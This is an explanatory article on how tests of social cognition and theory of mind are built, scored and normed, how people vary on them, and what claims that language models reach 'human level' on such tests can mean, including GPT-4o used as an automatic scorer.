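# Norming AI tests of social cognition against human variation

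## What do tests of social cognition ask, and what does a score mean?

Social cognition is the set of abilities people use to perceive, interpret and respond to other people, such as reading a face or a tone of voice, working out what somebody wants, and judging what would be rude. Psychologists have tested these abilities for decades, mostly to compare some people with others, such as younger children with older ones or patients with healthy volunteers. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer written prompts) and have described the results as at, above or below "human level". How informative these descriptions are depends on what the tests contain and how psychologists turn answers into scores.

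Most of the tests target one part of social cognition, theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict behaviour. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example in which a friend remarks on the heat to someone standing near a closed window, and the listener understands that the friend would like it open.

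The field's terminology is inconsistent. "Theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff, and *At the heart of human communication*, a review of the field, lists "mindreading", "folk psychology" and "social understanding" as rival terms with slightly different emphases. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to get a panel of experts to agree on definitions. The panel preferred "mentalizing" for the ability itself and wanted to reserve "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that a person may draw on when mentalizing, such as the knowledge that minds differ between people. No definition won unanimous support, and studies of AI systems still commonly use "theory of mind" for the ability.

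Theory of mind is only one part of social cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, lists it alongside social perception (interpreting faces, voices and posture) and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. None of the five tests below involves dealing with another person over time, so a system could score high on all of them without being tested on most of these social skills.

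### Five tests

Wimmer and Perner devised the false belief task for young children. In their story, as *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* retells it, a boy puts an object in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is away. The child has to say where the boy will look when he comes back. A child who answers "in the cupboard" has distinguished the boy's belief from their own knowledge. In a harder, second-order version, the boy secretly watches his mother move the object, and the test taker has to work out where she thinks he will look.

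Adults rarely find either version difficult. Even second-order tasks stop distinguishing between people above a mental age of about six, according to *Another advanced test of theory of mind*, the 1997 paper that introduced the first Eyes Test. Many autistic adults also pass them, so researchers looked for harder material, as *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* explains.

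One result was the Strange Stories, which Happé (1994) introduced in *An advanced test of theory of mind* and White, Hill and colleagues later adapted for children in *Revisiting the Strange Stories*. A character says something that is not literally true, and the test taker explains why. In one story, a mother cooks her daughter's favourite meal, the girl keeps watching television without thanking her, and the mother remarks on how polite the girl is. Strachan's team gave each answer up to two points, depending on how fully it explained the remark and whether it referred to what the character thinks or feels.

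The hinting task consists of ten short passages in which one character drops a hint and the test taker must say what the character wants. *A Study of Theory of Mind in Paranoid Schizophrenia* describes an item in which a businessman, after a long, hot day on the road, hints to a colleague that he would like to be left to rest for a few minutes. A correct first answer earns two points. If the first answer is wrong, the examiner gives another cue, and a correct answer then earns one point. The maximum total score is 20.

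In the faux pas test, somebody says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and tells her they are horrible and she should replace them. The test taker has to notice that Lisa should not have said this and that she did not know the curtains were new. The story therefore involves both what Lisa knew and how Jill felt.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the Eyes Test) uses 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes rather than stories. For each photograph, the test taker picks which of four words (for example, serious, ashamed, alarmed or bewildered) best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Guessing yields about 9 correct answers. Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) acknowledge in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* that the task covers only the first step of theory of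 mind. A test taker may recognise compassion in a pair of eyes without having to work out what the compassion is about.

These tests come in several versions, and the differences affect scoring. Strachan's team dropped the extra cue from the hinting task and marked each answer right or wrong. For the faux pas test, they counted only the final question, about what the speaker knew, whereas the original rules require correct answers to all four questions. Their faux pas stories, like the children's version they drew on, always contain a faux pas, so a test taker who answered "no, she didn't know" every time would get full marks. The adult version described in *Theory of mind profile and cerebellar alterations in remitted bipolar disorder* prevents this by mixing ten faux pas stories with ten harmless ones. A score on one version has no fixed equivalent on another.

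### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose a test has 20 items, each a scored question or story, and a scoring key, which is the rule that determines which answers count as correct. If someone gets 18 items right, their raw score is 18. That score is nearly uninformative by itself because the items might be trivially easy or very hard.

To interpret a score of 18, a psychologist needs a normative sample, a group of people whose scores are used for comparison with those of later test takers. Suppose two samples are available. A cross-section of a city's adults averages 12 correct, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3. A group of 100 university students averages 18, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A z score expresses distance from the sample mean in standard deviations, so compared with the city's adults, the test taker gets $z = (18 - 12)/3 = 2$.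 If the city's scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 98th percentile, higher than some 98% of the sample. Compared with the students, the test taker gets a z score of 0 because 18 is their average.

The percentile among the students is less obvious. Suppose 20 of them got full marks, 24 scored 19, another 24 scored 18, and the remaining 32 scored lower. A score of 18 is then exactly average but beats only 32 of the 100 students, because 44 did better and 24 tied. (Some test makers count ties differently, which would change this figure considerably.) The students' scores also show a ceiling effect, meaning that they bunch at the top of the test, which hides differences among high scorers. A perfect score is only 1.2 standard deviations above the students' average and beats only 80 of the 100. The test can't distinguish among the 20 students with full marks, who may differ a great deal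 in ability.

In real data, too, how good a score looks depends on the comparison group. Baron-Cohen's team gave the Eyes Test to several groups without an autism diagnosis. Adults from community classes and libraries averaged 26.2 out of 36, Cambridge undergraduates 28.0, and a small group with above-average IQ 30.9. A score of 30 is thus about one standard deviation above the mean in the first group, half a standard deviation above it among the undergraduates, and slightly below it in the high-IQ group. The high-IQ group had only 14 members, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

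The test taker who scored 18 might have scored 16 on another day, through tiredness or one fewer lucky guess. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between test takers rather than chance. Among the city's adults, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 9. If 7.2 of that comes from lasting differences, reliability is $7.2/9 = 0.8$, and chance alone typically moves a score by $\sqrt{1.8}$, or about 1.3 points. The students' variance is only about 2.7. If chance moved their scores by the same amount, reliability among them would fall to about a third, even though the test is the same. Chance would probably move their scores less, because they are so close to the maximum, but reliability still depends on the group tested, so a test maker cannot quote one figure for every use.

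Interpreting the 18 also requires knowing what the test measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A story test might partly measure reading comprehension, and a test built on words such as "despondent" and "incredulous" might partly measure vocabulary, which is why the Eyes Test comes with a glossary. One check is convergent validity, the degree to which tests said to measure the same ability agree with each other. Each step in the inference from a score to an ability needs its own evidence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, object that researchers skip this work when they treat passing a false belief task as proof that the test taker can attribute false beliefs, and treat that in turn as proof of theory of mind.

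### What "human level" can mean

All the z scores and percentiles above are norm-referenced, meaning they give a test taker's position relative to the people in the normative sample. A criterion-referenced score compares performance with a fixed standard, as in a driving test. If the standard for the invented test were 17 correct answers, a test taker with 18 would pass regardless of how others scored.

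The threshold for "human level" has to be derived from people, and there are at least four ways to do so, although the term sounds like a single pass-or-fail criterion. On the invented test, the four methods would set the threshold as follows.

| Meaning of "human level" | Bar among the city's adults | Bar among the students |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 12 | 18 |
| The typical range (middle 90% of people) | 7 to 17 | 15 to 20 |
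| The best people (top 1%) | 19 | 20 |
| An error-free standard | 20 | 20 |

A system that answers 18 of the 20 questions correctly scores far above the average city adult and just above the typical range for that group. It matches the average student but scores below the best people in either group. Someone could truthfully report it as above, at or below human level.

The error-free standard is the only one that doesn't change with the sample, and most people in either group would fail it. It also assumes that the answer key is right. That assumption is safe for the boy and the cupboard, where the story determines the answer. It is less safe for the Eyes Test, because Baron-Cohen's team had no objective way to establish what the people in the photographs felt and so chose the correct words by consensus. A perfect score on that test means agreeing with the most popular choice on all 36 items.

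Published work uses several of these meanings. Burnell and colleagues propose a norm-referenced score, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. They treat a score above the sample median as matching at least half of the people, and a score at the 99th percentile as matching almost anyone in the sample. They also consider requiring systems to match the sample maximum, but note that its margin of error is hard to estimate. Their sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as the reference point for artificial general intelligence and gives systems a percentage score for how close they come to it. This is closer to a criterion, though it still depends on a choice about which people to count.

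Strachan and colleagues base their claims of performance at or above "human levels" on a statistical comparison of two sets of scores. One set came from 15 runs of each model per test, each run being an independent session. The other came from about 50 people per test, recruited online, all native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions. A significant difference means that the runs tended to score higher or lower than these people did. It doesn't show what fraction of people the model beats, and many individuals can outscore a model that is "above human levels" in this sense.

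### Outside the population

Any norm is tied to the population that the test maker sampled. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody would assess young children with the SAT, an American college admission test built for older adolescents. A language model is a more extreme case because it does not belong to any human population. Its z score can still be calculated, and 18 correct answers give a z score of 2 against the city's adults whether a person or a program produced them. But the conclusion that a psychologist would ordinarily draw from that score is doubtful for a program.

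Baron-Cohen and colleagues used evidence from people to justify reading a low Eyes Test score as a sign of social difficulty. In their study, 15 adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism scored well below the other groups, and scores tended to be lower in people who reported more autistic traits (a correlation of −0.53). Neither finding carries over to a language model without fresh evidence. Comparing the abilities of models and people would require what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal ability in both groups. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI systems with human tests and build new ones. That seems stronger than the argument requires, and they grant that comparing models with people on such tests can offer insight into what models can do. A score still shows how many questions a model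 answered correctly, even where it is poor evidence of a human-like trait.

The tests' original purpose also causes problems. Clinicians mostly want to detect impairment, so they need a test that separates a mild deficit from ordinary performance, and it matters little to them if everyone without a deficit scores about the same. Claims that a model exceeds people concern the top of the scale, where twenty of the hundred invented students already have full marks.

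## How much do people differ in social cognition?

Two people may score differently on a test of social cognition because one is better at it, but scores also change when the same person retakes the test, and they may drift as that person ages. Groups, such as men and women or the citizens of two countries, differ on average. Accuracy also depends on who the test taker is trying to understand, so someone who reads their compatriots well may do poorly with foreigners. These sources of variation differ a lot in size, and any of them can change how good a score looks.

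Most of the large datasets come from the Eyes Test, which is short and easy to put online. These datasets are limited because the test relies on vocabulary and shows only white faces.

### Individuals

*Sex and age differences in “theory of mind” across 57 countries* (Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues, 2022) analyses the largest dataset, which covers nearly 300,000 volunteers aged 16 to 70 who spoke English well enough to know the words in the test. Women averaged 27.62 out of 36 (standard deviation 3.92) and men averaged 26.94 (standard deviation 4.05). If the scores follow a bell curve, the middle 90% of people score between about 21 and 34. That range spans about 13 points, whereas the average scores of women and men differ by less than one point.

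Part of this spread goes with general cognitive ability. Alvarez, Velthorst and colleagues (2023), in *Reading the mind in the eyes and cognitive ability*, found a correlation of 0.48 between Eyes Test scores and estimated IQ among 505 people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 23%. Genes matter too. Greenberg and colleagues cite a twin study that attributed 28% of the variation to genetic differences, with a margin of error running from 13% to 42%. (These shares can't be added up, since some of the same genes may affect IQ.)

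### The same person over time

Some of the spread is noise. Greenberg and colleagues estimate the test's reliability at 0.80 in their main sample, which implies that chance typically moves a score by $4 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.80}$, or about 1.8 points. *Social cognition or social class and culture?* (Dodell-Feder, Ressler and Germine, 2019), an online study, reports a lower reliability of 0.71 and a slightly larger spread, and the same calculation gives 2.3 points. A gap of two or three points between two people could easily vanish or reverse if they took the test again. Both estimates are based on how consistently people answer the items within one sitting, so they don't capture how a person's performance varies from day to day.

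The evidence conflicts on how scores change during adulthood. In Greenberg's data, average scores rose until about age 20 and then fell slowly, with a steeper fall after about 50 in women and 58 in men. If the fitted slopes are in test points per year, as their size suggests, the total loss between 20 and 70 is about 1 point for women and 1.2 for men, or between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. Dodell-Feder and colleagues found instead that, among the 9,271 people who took their full Eyes Test, scores climbed steeply through adolescence and then kept rising by 0.006 standard deviations a year, or 0.3 over fifty years.

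Other evidence favours a decline with age. *Mindreading From the Eyes Declines With Aging* (Kynast, Quinque and colleagues, 2020) reports a decline among 1,603 people, and Greenberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 672 older adults did worse than 790 younger ones on several kinds of theory of mind task. Dodell-Feder's team suspects that vocabulary, which grows with age, raises older people's scores on the Eyes Test. Results from two simpler emotion tests in the same study support this. Performance on those tests peaked between the ages of about 16 and 22 and then stayed level, whereas performance on a test of processing speed fell by more than one and a half standard deviations between 17 and 70.

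These two online studies compare people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people through life, so their curves mix the effects of ageing with differences in schooling between generations and in who takes internet tests at 65. The best guess is probably that the underlying ability declines modestly with age and that the Eyes Test partly hides the decline. Test makers can adjust for age without knowing the cause. *Age- and Sex-Specific Standard Scores* (Kynast, Polyakova and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives norms for the German version of the test from 966 healthy adults aged 20 to 79.

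### Sex, schooling and race

Researchers usually express group differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Greenberg's averages for women and men give a $d$ of 0.17, which is small. Women scored clearly higher in 36 of the 57 countries, and men did so in none. Some of the other 21 countries may have had too few participants to show a difference, since samples ranged from 112 people in Vietnam to 176,402 in the United States. Greenberg's team also reviewed 16 studies of translated versions of the test and found a significant female advantage in 12.

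Women's advantage is not limited to tests that use photographs of eyes. *Evidence of assortative mating for theory of mind via facial expressions* tested about 100 couples and found that women also outscored their male partners on a story test. But *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* (Baron-Cohen, Bowen and colleagues, 2015) found no sex difference among about 400 autistic adults.

Education has a much larger effect, at least at the extremes. In Dodell-Feder and colleagues' study, people with a college degree outscored those with only a middle-school education by 1.05 standard deviations. But education explained only 6% of the variation in Eyes Test scores, partly because just 4% of participants were in the lowest category. Participants were as young as 10, so many in that category were probably still at school, and some of the gap must reflect age. The effect remained when the researchers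 controlled for age and other characteristics, though they then compared only two broad levels of schooling. Greenberg's team found a weaker effect of education in its main dataset and none in three smaller ones.

White participants in Dodell-Feder's study scored between 0.55 and 0.75 standard deviations above the other racial groups, with the largest gap between white and Black participants. Non-Hispanic participants scored 0.33 standard deviations above Hispanic participants. These gaps seem to reflect the test more than differences in social ability. On a test that asked people to label faces of several races as happy, sad, angry or fearful, white and Black participants did not differ significantly, and Hispanic participants did as well as everyone else. The use of only white faces doesn't seem to explain the gaps by itself, because another of the tests also used only white faces and produced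 smaller gaps. Uncommon words and culturally specific ideas about expressions remain plausible explanations.

Social status may also be related to performance on tests other than the Eyes Test. *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy* (Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues, 2025) used an emotion test that shows faces in a social context. People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder were more accurate, both in a Czech sample and across 12 cultural groups.

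### Countries

The clearest evidence on nationality comes from *Does Culture Shape Our Understanding of Others’ Thoughts and Emotions?* (Quesque, Coutrot and colleagues, 2022), which gave 587 healthy people in 12 countries a faux pas test and a test of facial emotions. Differences between countries accounted for more than 20% of the variation on each test, after controlling for age, gender and education. In *Questioning the Universal Application of Neurocognitive Tests*, Inserm, the French medical research institute where the study's lead researcher works, puts the figure for the faux pas test at about a quarter.

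A share of 20% is large for a single background characteristic, but the other 80% of the variation is among people from the same country. The standard deviation of the national averages is $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$ times the standard deviation within a country. If a country's average is one standard deviation above the international average, relative to other countries, its people score on average about half a within-country standard deviation above the international average.

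In Inserm's examples, all the English participants thought it a faux pas to mistake a restaurant customer for a waiter, but only 65% of the Canadians did. All the English participants considered it normal to give up a bus seat for an elderly person, but 21% of the Chinese participants called it a faux pas. The English did best overall on the faux pas test, which was devised in the UK, and according to Inserm the translations did not explain their higher scores. On the emotion test, most Canadian and Brazilian participants confused fear with surprise, which English and Argentinian participants almost never did.

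The study averaged about 49 people per country across 18 sites, so differences in recruitment between sites could have inflated the figure for nationality. But recruitment would have to differ a lot to produce disagreements as specific as the one about the waiter.

### Clinical groups and overlap

The study by Alvarez and colleagues also included 563 people with schizophrenia, who scored 0.73 standard deviations below the comparison group, and 159 autistic people, who scored 0.37 below it according to the paper's summary (0.34 in the main text). An earlier meta-analysis, which Dodell-Feder and colleagues cite, also found a gap of 0.73 for schizophrenia, but its gap for autism was 0.81, much larger than in the Alvarez study.

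The autistic participants in Alvarez's study had the highest average IQ of the three groups. After adjusting for IQ, the gap between the schizophrenia group and the comparison group shrank to 0.60, the gap for the autism group grew to 0.44, and the two clinical groups no longer differed significantly from each other. General ability therefore explained much of the apparent difference between the diagnoses, but not why both groups scored below the comparison group. Scores correlated only weakly with symptom severity, at about −0.1 in both conditions.

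Averages like these say little about individuals, as the overlap between groups makes clear. Take the 0.73 for schizophrenia and assume two bell curves of equal width. The curves cross halfway between the averages, 0.365 standard deviations from each. About 35.8% of the lower group lies above that point and 35.8% of the higher group lies below it, so the area that the curves share is

$$2\,\Phi(-0.73/2) \approx 0.72,$$

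where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. The two distributions overlap by 72%, and some 23% of people with schizophrenia score above the average of the comparison group. The same calculation for other differences on the Eyes Test gives the following figures.

| Groups (higher scorers first) | $d$ | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the first group outscores one of the second | Source of $d$ |
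|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 0.17 | 93% | 55% | Greenberg and colleagues |
| Non-Hispanic, Hispanic | 0.33 | 87% | 59% | Dodell-Feder and colleagues |
| No diagnosis, autistic | 0.37 | 85% | 60% | Alvarez and colleagues |
| No diagnosis, schizophrenia | 0.73 | 72% | 70% | Alvarez and colleagues |
| White, Black | 0.75 | 71% | 70% | Dodell-Feder and colleagues |
| College, middle school | 1.05 | 60% | 77% | Dodell-Feder and colleagues |

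Each group's average in the table falls well within the ordinary range of the group beside it. If "human level" were set at one group's average, many people in that group would score below the threshold and many in the other group would score above it. The gap between white and Black participants is also as large as the gap between healthy people and people with schizophrenia. Dodell-Feder's team sees this as a warning sign about the test, since there was no reason to expect social class and culture to matter as much as a serious psychiatric illness.

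### Who is being understood

A person's score also depends on the people shown in the test. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, people recognise facial emotions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. *Individual differences in emoji comprehension* cites a meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady that found the same advantage, and found that it shrinks when one group has had exposure to the other. This suggests that part of what looks like skill is familiarity with the group shown.

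The argument over autism depends on this point. The older view, which owes much to Simon Baron-Cohen's idea of "mindblindness", is that autistic people have a deficit in theory of mind that helps explain their social difficulties. There is extensive evidence for this view. *Challenging Empathic Deficit Models of Autism Through Responses to Serious Literature*, though critical of it, lists findings that autistic people have trouble recognising complex emotions (but not simple ones), infer emotions less accurately from still and moving faces, and do worse on several theory of mind tests. The lower Eyes Test scores in Alvarez's study fit this pattern.

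Damian Milton, drawing partly on personal experience, proposed the "double empathy problem" as an alternative. *The social self* quotes his definition, a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". On this view, autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ, and the failure is mutual. If so, a test built by and for non-autistic people would record only one side of the misunderstanding.

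If autistic people have a general deficit in social cognition, they should be less accurate than non-autistic people whoever they are trying to understand. If the trouble comes from a mismatch between the two groups, non-autistic people should be bad at understanding autistic people, and autistic people should understand each other better than they understand non-autistic people.

The prediction about non-autistic people has decent support. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed 81 adults from the general population videos of people recounting emotional events. The viewers continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For happy stories, the average correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad stories, it was 0.91 and 0.86. Each gap is about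 half a standard deviation. There was no significant difference for anger, fear or neutral stories. The clips featured only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so the result might be partly due to those four individuals.

Evidence that autistic people understand each other especially well is weaker. Cheang's team found that viewers with more autistic traits understood the autistic narrators no better than other viewers did. They also describe two earlier experiments in which autistic and non-autistic observers judged people from both groups. In one, both groups of observers had trouble reading autistic people's expressions in photographs. In the other, observers inferred mental states from animations of triangles that autistic or non-autistic people had moved. Non-autistic observers did better with animations made by their own group, but autistic observers did equally well with both.

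People's ratings of their own abilities favour Milton's account more strongly. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, autistic participants rated their own ability to read non-autistic people far lower than non-autistic participants rated theirs ($d$ = 1.29). They rated their ability to read autistic people slightly higher than non-autistic participants did ($d$ = 0.20), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Self-ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, but if autistic people had a general deficit, it would be odd for them to rate themselves lower only at reading non-autistic people.

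The best-known experimental evidence for double empathy did not replicate in a larger study. In the original experiment, 72 participants were arranged in chains, and each person retold a story to the next. Chains of autistic people passed on as much as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered repeat with 311 people at three sites, in which mixed chains did no worse than the others. For a fictional story, the data were about 8 times as probable under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it. For a factual text, they were 125 times as probable.

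The replication did not find the drop in performance that the double empathy account predicts when autistic and non-autistic people are mixed. But autistic chains also did about as well overall as non-autistic ones, which does not fit well with a broad communication deficit. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story somewhat faster, but nobody had predicted this effect and it only just reached significance. Participants in non-autistic chains reported the best rapport, and telling people about the diagnoses in their chain improved rapport. Retelling a story also depends heavily on memory and requires little inference about what anyone is thinking, so the experiment bears only indirectly on theory of mind.

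On balance, non-autistic people seem to misread autistic people, which an account based only on autistic people's deficits leaves out. But this doesn't mean that autistic people's lower test scores come only from a mismatch between the two groups. Experiments in which both groups judged both autistic and non-autistic people found little sign that autistic participants read autistic people better than non-autistic participants did.

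### Minds as points in a space

Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) offer a theory that would explain such findings and is not specific to autism. In *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, they argue that psychologists have studied how people represent mental states, such as a belief about where a ball is, but neglected how people represent the minds that produce those states. An optimist and a pessimist will think different things in the same situation, so someone who can tell which is which should guess their thoughts more accurately.

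The "Mind-space" proposal treats each mind as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as suspiciousness, intelligence and forgetfulness. To work out what someone is thinking, people combine information about the situation with that person's position in the space, giving more weight to whichever allows a more precise prediction. If a bear is chasing someone, the situation alone gives a good idea of what they are thinking, and their personality adds little. In a less extreme situation, personality may matter more.

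Conway and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the false belief task in which Anne moves Sally's ball from a basket to a box while Sally is away. The standard answer is that Sally will look for it in the basket. But if Sally is very suspicious, she may well expect that Anne has taken the ball, and check the box first. A test taker who has lived among untrustworthy people might give that answer without knowing anything about Sally, because in their experience an average person would check the box. Their answer would be scored as a failure to understand false beliefs.

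On this account, people can differ in at least four ways: how accurate their map of how minds vary is, how accurately they place a particular person on it, how well they know which thoughts go with which position, and how much effort they make to consult the map at all. Conway and colleagues conclude that it becomes "less meaningful" to speak of someone's general theory of mind ability, because the same person may understand one target well and another poorly. They do allow for some general ability, since people who pay more attention to others will tend to learn more about all kinds of minds. Existing tests can't separate these possibilities very well, because they mostly use anonymous characters or don't score whether the test taker allowed for a character's personality.

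*Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* (Long, Cuve and colleagues, 2022) describes a test whose correct answers, unlike those of the Eyes Test, come from the people being judged. The researchers filmed mock job interviews and privately asked the interviewers and candidates what they were thinking, for instance how well they thought they had performed. They also measured everyone's personality. Then 55 young adults watched the recordings and estimated the traits and thoughts of the people in them.

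Errors about traits went with errors about thoughts, as the theory predicts. The average effect was tiny, 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for each point of error on a five-point trait scale, but this average is misleading because opposite effects cancel out. For example, overrating a candidate's emotionality might lead a viewer to overestimate how nervous the candidate thinks they seem and to underestimate how confident they are of getting the job. The links between particular traits and particular thoughts were consistent across viewers, and they varied much more from question to question than they did when the researchers shuffled the trait labels. A general ability to read people wouldn't produce that pattern. However, viewers could still be inferring traits from thoughts, for example by sensing that a candidate feels nervous and concluding that the candidate is emotional.

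The same data give a rough idea of how much depends on the target. Whether viewers guessed too high or too low depended far more on the question and the person in the video (a variance of 377) than on the viewer (8), and another 506 was unexplained. The viewers may still have differed in skill, because someone who guessed much too high half the time and much too low the other half could have an average error of zero.

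## How are these tests built and normed for clinical use?

A clinician who gives a patient a test of social cognition usually wants to know whether the score is low enough to suggest an impairment. To make that judgment possible, test makers define the ability, write and pilot items, fix the rules for giving and scoring the test, and study its reliability and validity. They then recruit a normative sample, publish norms and, ideally, renew them as the population changes. Many tests of social cognition have not yet been normed. Mulet-Perreault, Landry and colleagues (2024) note in *Mini-SEA* that clinicians lack norms for several kinds of test, especially tests of social cognition.

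### Defining the ability

*Methodological issues in social cognition research*, a review of studies of autism and schizophrenia, reports that researchers have presented the same test as a measure of different abilities. This makes it hard to tell which ability is impaired when someone scores low.

The Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE), an American project to find tests good enough for treatment trials in schizophrenia, began by surveying experts. In *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE)*, slides on the project's early stages, Harvey, Penn and Pinkham (2012) report that 52 of the 118 researchers they invited replied, naming 96 domains of social cognition and 174 tests. The organisers reduced the domains to six and, after another survey, to four: emotion processing, social perception, theory of mind and attributional style (how a person tends to explain other people's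 actions, for example as deliberate or accidental).

It isn't clear that these are four separate abilities. Factor analysis can help test this by looking for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. In *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia*, Vita, Gaebel and colleagues (2022) found that several such studies had each identified different factors, while one that used SCOPE's scheme supported a single factor. They declined to recommend any factor model for clinical trials, but they do want clinicians to assess social cognition in every phase of schizophrenia.

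### Writing and piloting items

A team at the University of Birmingham wanted a test hard enough for older adolescents and adults. Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* that the team collected true stories from people aged 17 and 18 and treated each writer's own account of what the characters were thinking as the correct answer. The Eyes Test relies on consensus instead. The final test uses ten of the stories.

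Test developers try each item out on people to measure its difficulty, the proportion $p$ who answer correctly. An item scored right or wrong adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total score, before counting its correlations with other items. That is 0.25 for an item that half of people pass but 0.02 for one that 98% pass, so very easy items do little to separate people. In the Birmingham sample of 1,733 people aged 13 to 30, pass rates ranged from 16% to 58%.

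Test makers also want to know an item's discrimination, which is how well it separates people with more of the ability from people with less. They can check whether people who pass the item also do well on the rest of the test, or they can compare groups. Mulet-Perreault's team compared groups to shorten a ten-story faux pas test. They kept the five stories that best separated healthy older people from people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that often precedes Alzheimer's. This is sensible for a memory clinic, but a story that helps detect early dementia may not distinguish between two healthy adults.

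### Giving and scoring the test

Examiners have to give a test the same way to everyone, or differences between examiners will look like differences between patients. The rules for this can be detailed. *The Edinburgh Social Cognition Test (ESCoT)* (Baksh, Abrahams and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that uses ten short cartoons of everyday encounters, plus one for practice. If a participant gives an answer with too little detail, the examiner may prompt them, but only once per question and with a standard question such as "Can you tell me more about what you mean by that?"

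The Edinburgh test asks participants to answer in their own words. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to score, but Isernia, MacPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Italian adaptation of the Edinburgh Social Cognition Test (ESCoT)*, point out that two people can get the same score by quite different reasoning, which open answers may reveal. Somebody has to judge each open answer, which earns zero to three points depending on how well it draws on the context of the scene. A short answer can earn full marks.

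Scorers need a manual because a plausible answer can still miss the point. In one Birmingham story, a visitor with sensory needs goes to a noisy theme park attraction and covers her ears, feeling self-conscious. An actor playing a ferryman quietly hands her earplugs and stays in character. Test takers have to explain why she appreciated that he stayed in character. Following the manual, which lists many acceptable wordings, scorers accept any answer that means he helped without drawing attention to her. They reject the answer that he kept the experience immersive for everyone, which is true but leaves out why it mattered to her.

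To check that scorers apply a manual consistently, researchers have two of them mark the same answers. Simple agreement is misleading when one mark is much commoner than the other, so they often use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of answers on which the scorers agree and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. The Birmingham team trained four coders until each reached a kappa above 0.7 with the lead coder. This took at least 14 hours per coder, and marking the full set of answers would take one coder about 158 hours. Spot checks later found that two of the coders had drifted from the marking rules on some stories.

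### Models as scorers

Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the marking. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the story, the question, the manual and a participant's answer, and its mark matched the human coders' 89.4% of the time. After further training (fine-tuning) on 500 marked answers, it matched 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. The full manual worked slightly better than a summary, even though human coders found the full manual hard to apply consistently.

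For comparison, a scorer who always gave each story's more common mark would be right about 64% of the time overall, and 84% of the time on the hardest story, which most people fail. GPT-4o was right 87.3% of the time on that story before fine-tuning. If it passed about as many answers as the human coders did, chance agreement was 73% and its kappa was about 0.53, too low to qualify a human coder. After fine-tuning, it was right 94.8% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.81.

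The researchers also had the fine-tuned model re-mark stories on which the two coders had drifted, and the lead coder settled each disagreement. The model was closer than the coders to the lead coder's decisions in six of nine comparisons. The gaps were sometimes large. On one story a coder's kappa was 0.58 and the model's 0.93, while on another the same coder had 0.97 and the model 0.64. Coders who have drifted are fairly easy to outperform, and mistakes that the model and the coder shared would have gone unnoticed. Still, the model seems useful as a second marker.

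Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models mark answers well because they are good at mind-reading or because they follow the manual. One of their results suggests that neither is necessary. They trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, separately for each story. It saw only the participants' answers, not the story, the question or the manual, and still averaged 92.0%. Much of the marking may therefore depend on recognising the wording of good answers, so success at it is weak evidence of theory of mind.

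### SCOPE's comparison of tests

Test makers compare a new test with established ones because clear rules and consistent scorers don't guarantee convergent validity (agreement with other tests of the same ability). *Reliability and Validity of a Short Version* covers a short Norwegian version of The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), which shows videos of people lying or being sarcastic. The paper lists the hinting task and an emotion test among the measures that should agree with TASIT. It also lists measures of working memory, fatigue and other things that TASIT isn't supposed to measure.

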